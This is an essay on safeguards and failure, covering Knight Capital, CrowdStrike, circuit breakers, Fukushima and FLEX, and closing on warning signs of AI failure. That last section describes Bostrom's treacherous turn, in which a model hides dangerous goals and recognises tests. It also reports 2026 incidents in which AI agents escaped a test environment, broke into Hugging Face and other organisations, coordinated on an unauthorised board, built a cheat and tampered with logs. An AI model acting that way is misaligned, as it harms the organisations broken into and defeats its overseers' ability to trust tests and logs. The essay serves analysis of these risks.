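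In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

From 8:01 that morning, before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up but couldn't tell where it came from. Technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the same fault then appeared on those servers.

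Knight had no automatic way to stop the system. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it had no effect. The positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic halt at that limit would have stopped the trading in about a second. That limit might have caused false halts, because the account also held other positions, but even a limit of $200 million would have stopped the trading within a minute and a half. If the losses had stayed in proportion to the size of the positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million.

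Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster exercise. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small update to help the software recognise a new kind of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update made the software look up the 21st item in a list of 20, which crashed Windows.

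The mismatch had been there since February. Tests missed it because their setting for the 21st item was "accept anything", so the software never had to look the item up. The first live updates used the same setting and worked normally. CrowdStrike had a separate program that checked every update before release, but it failed to catch the problem because it also falsely assumed that the list had 21 items.

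CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had affected 8.5 million computers by then. These were less than 1 percent of Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that more than 97 percent were back online by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July.

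Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. In a regulatory filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), it reported losing $380 million in revenue and spending an extra $170 million, while saving $50 million on fuel because of the cancellations. These are the airline's own figures, and it also announced claims against CrowdStrike and Microsoft for at least $500 million in the same filing.

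Customers could do little to protect themselves. CrowdStrike released new versions of the software itself in stages, and cautious customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage this kind of update, and customers could not delay installing it.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company first sends a change to a few machines, which engineers call canaries after the birds miners used to detect gas. The company sends the change to a larger group if nothing goes wrong for a set time, and otherwise restores the previous version. CrowdStrike now also releases updates of this kind in stages.

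If the July update had gone to one in 1,000 of the affected computers first, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the company would probably have noticed within minutes. A small first group limits the harm even if nobody has foreseen the fault, just as distance from a store of explosives does.

Releasing software in stages is less good at revealing rare faults. The first group needs about 3,000 machines to have a 95 percent chance of showing a fault that affects one in 1,000, by the 3/n rule for tests without a failure. A fault that appears only on a certain date, or after a month of running, can pass through every stage. Knight had also installed its new code in stages over several days. But the exchange's programme began only on 1 August, so the earlier stages presumably tested none of the orders that caused the trouble.

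Waiting is also risky when attackers are already using a new method, because a computer stays exposed until it gets the update. Security companies send such updates quickly for this reason. A company could make the first stages very short for these updates, since a fault that crashes every machine shows up almost at once.

Rollback works only if the old version is safe and the machines can still receive it. Knight's old version contained the fault, and many of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed could not receive a rollback. A company can find both problems by practising a rollback before it needs one.

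### Stock-market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts a process automatically when it crosses a set limit. American exchanges introduced one for the whole stock market in 1988, after share prices fell more than 22 percent in a single day the previous October. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. A 20 percent fall stops trading for the rest of the day.

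The exchanges have changed the limits several times because, as with any automatic trip, a low limit can halt trading needlessly and a high one can miss a sharp fall. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote together, recounts the history. In October 1997 the first halt came after a fall of only 4.5 percent, and most people thought it unnecessary. The exchanges then raised the lowest limit to 10 percent. In May 2010 prices dropped by about 9 percent and recovered within minutes without triggering the breaker, and the exchanges lowered the limit to 7 percent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) finds the same trade-off in simulated AI traders.

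Tripping a reactor removes the danger by stopping the reaction, but a trading halt only gives people 15 minutes to think about the bad news. The halt's value therefore depends on how they behave before and during the pause. Traders who fear being locked in may sell early and push prices down to the level that triggers the halt, which economists call the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds this effect in a mathematical model. Investors can't sell during a halt, so they want to hold less as the limit approaches, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. The team then studied S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020 and found that prices swung more and trading increased as the market neared the limit, as the model predicts. But prices swing more in any steep fall, so it is hard to tell how much the limit itself adds.

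China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker with a first limit of 5 percent, then abolished it after it halted trading on two of its first four days. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices.

The American market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group concludes that the halts calmed the market and finds no evidence of a magnet effect, in which prices are pulled toward a threshold, at 7 or 13 percent. The index fell further after all four halts, once to a loss of 12.2 percent, but never reached 13. This is reasonable evidence against a pull at 13 percent. The evidence on 7 percent is weaker, because the index fell by at least 6 percent on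 only five days and reached 7 on four of them. The group's members run or trade on these markets, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

Other studies of that month reach broadly similar conclusions. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports bigger price swings immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most.

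A circuit breaker with a limit far outside normal price movements probably does little harm and may calm a panic. A tight limit can hasten the selling it was meant to stop. The S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent within a day only 16 times since 1962. Hui Chen, one of the economists who developed the model, told MIT Sloan that a country with more volatile shares should set wider limits. He also thinks the American market would probably have been fine without the trading halts in 2020.

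### What the protection costs

Most of these safeguards cost money even when there is no accident. Distance takes up land, a small stock leaves a factory idle when a delivery is late, and false trips stop production.

Safeguards can also cause accidents because, as Perrow pointed out, they add parts and connections to a system that may already be too complex. Designers added a metal plate to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a late safety measure. In 1966 the plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. CrowdStrike's security software was also a safeguard. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

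A safeguard also protects only against the kind and size of harm its designers planned for. The Fukushima plant had defences against a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the one that struck it in 2011 was more than twice as high. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that a hijacker could not break down. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out, and the captain tried to force the door but could not. The co-pilot flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may still have saved more lives than were lost because of them, but nobody can count the hijackings they deterred.

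## Should planners prepare for named accidents or for any accident?

A flood wall protects a plant only from floods up to a certain height. A portable pump can't keep water out, but it may help after a flood, a fire, a burst pipe or an accident nobody has thought of. Planners with a limited budget have to decide how much to spend on defences against particular accidents and how much on equipment and people that could help in many.

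### Wildavsky's case for resilience

In 1988 the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* that modern societies rely too much on anticipation, by which he meant predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. He usually preferred resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to learn from them.

Wildavsky (1979) proposed in *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, that people should guard against only the most likely or most serious dangers and deal with the rest as they occur. A country with several sources of energy, for example, could manage without any one of them, whatever the cause of its loss. His main reason is that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever materialise and can't tell beforehand which ones will. If they guard against all of them,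 they use up the money and skill they will need for the danger nobody predicted.

He also thought that wealth makes people safer because it gives them spare resources. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his comparison of a 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles, which killed relatively few people, with a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, that killed far more a year later. The comparison is weak evidence for resilience because the Managua earthquake struck directly under the city, and some of the difference in deaths probably came from California's building codes, which are a form of anticipation.

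According to the sociologist James Short (1990), who reviews the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky accepts anticipation where people can predict well what will happen and know well what to do about it. If either is missing, he would rely more on resilience. The ammonium nitrate in Beirut met both conditions, but an unknown fault in a new program meets neither. Earthquakes are a harder case because nobody can predict their dates, but anticipation still helps, since a strong building protects people whenever an earthquake happens.

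Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors. If each of 100 new technologies has a 1 percent chance of destroying the society that tries it, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, however much the society learns from smaller mistakes. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) acknowledge this problem in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, writing that when the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Wildavsky and his critics therefore disagree mostly about how many dangers could be catastrophic in this way.

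It also matters whose survival is at stake, because the passengers who died on Titan can't benefit from what other submersible operators learn from it. Short objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms for society as a whole and pays little attention to who gets which.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Perrow thought that some accidents were inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to avoid them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recounts that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin started the work and Karl Weick soon joined them. They doubted that trial and error suited organisations that a single error could ruin. They observed a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier, American air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and called them high-reliability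 organisations.

On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. Several people watch the same operation, so one can catch what another misses. The organisation is strictly hierarchical on ordinary days, but in an emergency, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. Weick and others later described further habits these organisations share, such as treating small errors as signs of bigger trouble.

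Spare staff and front-line authority could help in many kinds of accident, so they appeal to planners who don't know what is coming. But there is little evidence of how much they help. The Berkeley researchers studied only organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether less successful ones had the same habits. Even a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 dangerous operations without a disaster rule out only a risk above about one in 10,000 per operation. An organisation that carries out 10,000 operations a year could still average about one disaster a year.

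In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that much of air traffic control's safety comes from its design. Controllers keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake. An organisation that copied their teamwork but lacked this margin might do much worse.

Researchers in resilience engineering, a field that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods helped to found in the 2000s, also want organisations to adapt better. Hollnagel contrasts "Safety-I", the effort to stop things going wrong, with "Safety-II", the effort to study and support whatever makes everyday work go right. Woods, in *Resilience and the Ability to Anticipate*, warns that an organisation can collapse suddenly if it overlooks signs that its capacity to adapt is shrinking. For instance, two hospitals may treat patients equally well on an ordinary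 day, but only one with free beds can cope with a bus crash.

Leveson replies that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a straw man, and she calls Safety-II "a giant step backward". She finds almost no examples or citations for the beliefs he attributes to engineers, such as the belief that human operators are like machines. She notes that many designers count on operators to correct equipment failures. She agrees that flexibility matters but thinks it has to be part of the design of the whole system. If a valve is installed where operators can't reach it, for example, they can't use it to improvise a response.

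Her complaint about missing citations seems fair, though her own evidence about what engineers believe is mostly her 40 years of experience. The best evidence for the approach she defends comes from the US Navy, which lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After the Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict design rules, inspections and records for the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. (The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified.)

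Submarines improved in other ways too, and admirers of high-reliability organisations also cite the nuclear navy, so its record can't settle the dispute. Resilience engineers can't point to a similar record, partly because nobody has a good measure of adaptability.

### A plan that could not work

A plan meant to cover any accident may be useless when one happens. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans "fantasy documents" when they reassure people that an organisation is in control but have no chance of working. One of his examples is the oil-spill plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska, which he had already examined in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989).

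Alyeska, the company that ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil companies, wrote the spill plan. About two-thirds of its 248 pages were maps and lists of equipment. State regulators insisted that it cover a spill of 200,000 barrels, and Alyeska added that such a spill was "highly unlikely". In the plan's scenario for a spill of that size, the wind blows at 5 knots, every message gets through and all the agencies work together smoothly. Crews recover half of the oil at sea and 15 percent from the shore, and only about 5 percent stays in the environment.

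On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Workers had unloaded the floating barriers from the only barge that could carry them to the ship, and reloading delayed the barge by ten hours. Alyeska's full emergency crew took at least 14 hours to arrive. Responders had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, but needed nearly 500,000 for an effective response. On the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour made it unsafe to work near the ship.

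Clarke doubts that a quicker response could have contained the oil while the water was calm, as some people thought, because the slick was too large even for the best equipment of the time. The shortage of dispersant supports his view, since responders had less than 1 percent of what they needed, however fast they moved.

He doesn't think greed is enough to explain it, because the state had approved the plan and the Coast Guard had cut back its own monitoring of ships. Twelve years without a catastrophic spill had made all of them complacent. He also suspects there was too much organisation, with at least five plans covering the sound. When no agency protected the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay, local fishers pooled their money, bought barriers from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out.

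Clarke regards most corporate contingency plans as fantasy documents (Grist, 2010). This may be too sweeping, since plans that work attract less attention from sociologists. The fishers saved one bay, and they could have started sooner if the barriers had been stored locally, so their success doesn't show that people do better without plans. The American hospital that lost its computers coped partly because it had planned for hurricanes and mass casualties.

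A written plan also gives outsiders something to check. Anyone who compared the stock of dispersant with the 200,000-barrel scenario could have seen that it was far too small, and an unannounced drill might have revealed that the barge was empty. After the spill, Alaska required operators of large tankers to have access to enough equipment to contain and clean up 300,000 barrels within 72 hours. Inspectors can count this equipment, though the 72-hour target is still optimistic in a storm.

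### Fukushima

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s, its engineers allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was about 10 metres above sea level.

Other estimates were much higher. In 2002 a government panel concluded that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off north-east Japan, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that such a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. A calculation based on the tsunami of the year 869 gave about 9 metres. Managers considered these figures too uncertain to act on and asked Japan's society of civil engineers to study the question. TEPCO reported the 15.7 metres to the nuclear regulator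 on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable to evacuees, partly because a sea wall built for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. This is a reasonable argument about the wall, but watertight rooms for the electrical equipment, or a generator and switchboard up the hill, could have helped whatever the direction of the wave.

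The earthquake on 11 March cut the plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later the tsunami flooded the buildings and left only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators usable. Two others survived, but the flood disabled the switchboards that distributed their power. Reactors 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, so the lights in their control room went out and the gauges stopped working.

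The emergency plans did not fit this situation. Japanese guidance allowed designers to ignore a long loss of all alternating current, on the assumption that workers would soon repair the power lines or the generators. TEPCO's procedures for severe accidents relied on electricity from a neighbouring reactor, but the neighbouring reactors had lost power too. The procedures also relied on operators being able to read the gauges and open the important valves from the control room. The government's emergency centre, 5 kilometres away, also lost power and communications. It had no filters against radioactive dust, and officials abandoned it after four days.

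Operators took batteries from cars and buses and wired them to the gauges. On the evening of 11 March, a gauge showed that water still covered the fuel in reactor 1. The reading was wrong, and the fuel had probably been melting for some time. To release pressure from the building around the reactor, workers studied drawings to find valves they could open by hand, then went into the dark, radioactive building. They opened one valve partway, but radiation forced a second team to turn back, and others had to find a portable compressor to open the remaining valve.

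They also used fire engines to pump water into the reactors. TEPCO had bought the engines for firefighting after a 2007 earthquake started a fire at another of its plants. The site manager, Masao Yoshida, secretly ignored an order from his superiors to stop pumping seawater. Wildavsky and the Berkeley researchers would have hoped for both the new use of spare equipment and the decision made at the front line.

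The workers' improvised measures at Fukushima Daiichi were not enough to keep the reactors cool. Water from the fire engines first reached reactor 1 more than 12 hours after the tsunami, but its fuel had probably begun to melt within about four. Much of the water also leaked into other pipes. An explosion at reactor 1 damaged a power cable that workers had just finished laying to reactor 2. The fuel in all three operating reactors melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

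Improvisation succeeded in better conditions at Fukushima Daini, a plant about 12 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi. The tsunami was lower there. It disabled cooling at three of the four reactors, but one outside power line survived and the control rooms still had working gauges. About 200 workers laid roughly 9 kilometres of heavy cable, mostly by hand, and restored cooling before any fuel melted. TEPCO ran both plants, so the electricity, information and extra time probably mattered more than any difference in people's ability to adapt.

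### Portable pumps for any loss of power

In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for an extreme natural event that cuts off their power and normal cooling. The industry responded with FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". Each site stores sets of portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables, usually one more set than it has reactors. Depots near Memphis and Phoenix can send more equipment within about a day.

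Operators begin with the equipment already installed and try to make its batteries last. If the batteries hold 2,000 ampere-hours and the plant draws 400 amperes, they last 5 hours. Operators might cut the current to 160 amperes by switching off everything they can spare, and the batteries would then last 12.5 hours. A crew that needs 6 hours to clear a road, tow a generator and connect it would finish in time only if operators had reduced the current.

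A portable pump can be enough because a reactor gives off much less heat after it shuts down. A day later, a reactor that normally produces 2,400 megawatts of heat still produces about 0.5 percent of that, or 12 megawatts. It takes about 2.6 megajoules to heat and boil away a kilogram of cold water, so the reactor needs

12 / 2.6 ≈ 4.6 kilograms of water a second

or about 17 tonnes an hour, which a fire engine can easily supply. But the pressure in the reactor may be 70 atmospheres, and a fire engine's pump typically delivers about 10. Operators have to lower the pressure first, using valves that often need electricity or compressed air.

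FLEX planners name the effect, a loss of power and cooling, and leave the cause open. Invented figures show why this works well alongside defences against particular causes. Suppose a plant could lose all power in 20 ways, each with a yearly probability of one in 10,000, and planners have thought of 12. If they build a defence against each of the 12 that works 95 percent of the time, the yearly probability of losing power falls from one in 500 to

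(12 × 0.05 + 8) × 0.0001 = 0.00086

or about one in 1,160. If they instead buy portable equipment that works in only 60 percent of cases but whatever the cause, the probability of losing power and failing to replace it is 20 × 0.4 × 0.0001, or one in 1,250. With both, it is about one in 2,900. This assumes that the failures are independent, but a flood that comes over the wall may also block the road to the pump store.

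FLEX doesn't help with every accident. The operators at Three Mile Island had power and working pumps but misunderstood what was happening. A large pipe break could damage the fuel before anyone connected a hose. The standard FLEX plan also assumes that the plant's batteries survive, but two of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima lost theirs.

The stored equipment also depends on foresight, because engineers have to decide how large a flood or earthquake the store must withstand. After Fukushima, American plants recalculated these hazards, and some found that they could be larger than the plants were built to withstand. In 2019 the NRC's commissioners voted three to two to drop a proposed requirement to protect FLEX equipment against the recalculated hazards. The majority thought the NRC could deal with individual plants where necessary. But without the requirement, a plant that has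 underestimated a flood could lose both its installed and portable generators to it.

No American plant has yet needed FLEX to prevent a meltdown. In August 2020 a windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the grid for about a day. The NRC's analysts estimated that the event had about an 8 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, even after counting some benefit from the FLEX equipment. The plant's installed generators kept running, so the event didn't test whether the portable ones could replace them.

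## Would a dangerous AI failure give warning first?

Nuclear operators know at once when a plant loses power, so they know when to fetch the portable pumps. Researchers disagree about whether such a clear signal would come before the most serious AI failures. Many of them worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This has never happened, so people have to reason from how fast AI is improving and from smaller failures, including several in 2026.

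### Smoke without an alarm

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley gave students a questionnaire to fill out in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 percent reported it.

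The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thinks the students were more afraid of looking silly than unsure about the smoke. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. Yudkowsky expects warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly every kind of intellectual work as well as people can. He thinks people will be able to explain away each sign, so anyone who acts on one will risk looking foolish.

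Yudkowsky doesn't expect experts to give much warning of AGI. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he did it himself. Yudkowsky argues that AI researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. He once asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively.

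Wright and Fermi are memorable because they were so wrong, and their mistakes show only that experts can fail to see that something is close. Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 researchers, whose combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to do all occupations within 121 years, but of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44. This evidence is weaker if, as a reader of the essay suggested, the people who gave the longer estimate had first answered questions about several single occupations and pushed the last date back to stay consistent. Even so, a forecast that can shift by 77 years depending on how the question is asked isn't much use as an alarm.

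Another reader compared the wait for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the 1 comes up. If breakthroughs arrive like this, we can't use the length of a quiet period to predict when the next will come, just as we can't use the age of some pumps to predict when they will fail.

A third reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Someone could therefore choose a milestone for AI in advance, even a fairly arbitrary one, and train people to act when a system reaches it. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think that no alarm will appear by itself, but they don't rule out creating one deliberately.

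### The treacherous turn

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), excerpted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a danger that might come without warning. He imagines years in which driverless vehicles and military robots sometimes kill people by mistake, and better software makes these accidents rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general system and test it in isolation, where its behavior keeps improving as they make it more intelligent, so they release it and disaster follows.

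Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI system that behaves well at first and later becomes dangerous. The system may behave well while it is weak because that is the best way to pursue its own goals, and stop once it is too strong for anyone to resist. It may also have no such plan and just discover a new way to achieve the goal its makers gave it. In Bostrom's example, a system meant to make its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

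If a system might be hiding something, good behaviour says little. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new system is dangerous. A safe system gets through a day of tests without incident 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous one that hides nothing does so half the time. After ten clean days, the odds that the system is dangerous are

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.5 / 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00018

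or about 1 in 5,500. But if a dangerous system behaves exactly like a safe one during the tests, the probability stays at 10 percent after ten clean days or ten thousand. Models that can recognise a test therefore weaken what tests can reveal.

Researchers who understood a model's internal workings well enough might still find the hidden goal behind a treacherous turn before it happened, as an inspector could find the hidden crack in the tank.

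### The case for gradual change

Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, set out the opposing view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so it usually comes first. He thinks a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an impact as a good one. Weaker systems would therefore transform the world before anyone built a very powerful one, and people would have plenty of evidence that something big was coming.

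Christiano proposed calling change "slow" if the economy doubles over some period of four years before it doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy grows by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even his slow version would be extremely fast by historical standards.

Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his pattern, and the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against him. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours but cannot build rockets. If AI went through a similar stage, it would be nearly useless until shortly before it became very powerful. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas companies try to make AI useful at every stage. This reply has held up well so far, since millions of people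 use systems that fall short of AGI.

But gradual progress doesn't guarantee gradual failure, and Christiano doesn't claim it does. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he expects AI systems to fail badly from time to time. For example, an automated company might disappear with its customers' money. He worries that people may fix small failures so well that they never have a medium-sized one as a warning. Meanwhile, they would come to rely on automated systems so heavily that they couldn't recover if many failed together. A war or serious cyberattack could then start a collapse. It could be sudden even if that reliance had grown slowly, just as a concrete beam with too much steel can break suddenly under a slowly increasing load.

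In a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary economic growth followed by a sudden end. The three men's views lead to different predictions:

| | Yudkowsky | Bostrom's treacherous turn | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | Ordinary growth until close to the end | No particular prediction | Doubles in four years before it doubles in one |
| Smaller failures | Some, but people can explain each of them away | Rarer as systems get smarter, until the turn | From time to time, some of them serious |
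| Expert opinion before the end | Still divided | Reassured by the safety record | Mostly aware that AI is transforming the world |

### Steady averages and sudden jumps

All three could be right about a period of steady AI progress, so a smooth trend doesn't favour any of them much. Whether a trend looks smooth also depends on which measure is used.

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capabilities index. The best score on it has recently risen by a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark uses unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve without instructions. The best AI score on it was 0.50 percent in March 2026, about 30 percent in July and 62.7 percent in early September.

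Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities were missing in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

Suppose a task needs 30 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a model gets each step right with probability p. The chance of completing the task is p³⁰:

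| Steps the model gets right | Tasks it completes |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

Steady improvement in the left column produces a sudden rise in the right one. If ARC-AGI-3 worked like this, a score of 0.50 percent would mean the model got about 16 percent of steps wrong, and a score of 62.7 percent would mean it got about 1.5 percent wrong. So the scoring can account for part of the jump, but errors would still have fallen very quickly, about tenfold in six months.

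The scoring argument is also less reassuring than it may seem. The risk that a model breaks into a power company depends on whether it can complete the whole break-in, and that ability can appear suddenly even if the model improves smoothly at every step. Researchers who track the steps may be able to predict this, but only if they know which steps matter and how many the break-in takes. A change to the software around a model can also suddenly change what the model can do. The 62.7 percent score came from ARC Prize's standard setup, and the same model scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a setup that used its developer's tools for managing information.

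A steadily rising index shows that the danger is growing, but not when it will lead to a failure, because nobody knows at what level a failure would occur.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

People want to know how often a model will do something harmful, as well as what it can do. A behaviour too rare to show up in testing may appear every day once millions of people use the model.

Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to forecast rare harmful responses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test question, they estimated how likely the model was to respond harmfully. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can sometimes calculate a one-in-a-million chance without asking the question a million times. The team then compared samples of different sizes and found that the highest probability of a harmful response to any question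 in a sample grew predictably with the number of questions.

Suppose a developer tests a model and finds that the worst of 1,000 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, while the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The chance has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 100,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of a million about 1 in 60. The developer would then have reason to fix the problem before release, even though nobody had seen a harmful answer.

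Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. This is an advance on waiting for a failure, and it suits accidents of a known kind but unknown timing. The method works only if someone names the harmful behaviour beforehand and real users ask roughly the kinds of questions that the testers sampled.

The forecasts are also harder to apply to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own and may affect each other. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a way to cheat on a task. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one discovers it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent. Probably only one or two will cheat if they work separately, but all 1,200 could if they can exchange messages. Cheating that looked rare in tests of single agents could then become common within hours.

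### The incidents of 2026

Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models, running with reduced safeguards, got out of their isolated test environment and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others.

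OpenAI let outside investigators study the incident at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs.

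Two other groups of incidents came to light in the following months. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. The agents accessed a Medicare portal in June.

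| Incident | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 30 July | Up to 3 or 4 months |
| Agents access a Medicare portal | June | By 25 September | About 3 months |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8 to 10 days |

These delays include both the time it took to notice an incident and any time the company spent investigating before it went public. The two can be separated in the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out. OpenAI's staff had been investigating internally when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some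 login credentials and learned that it had already done so.

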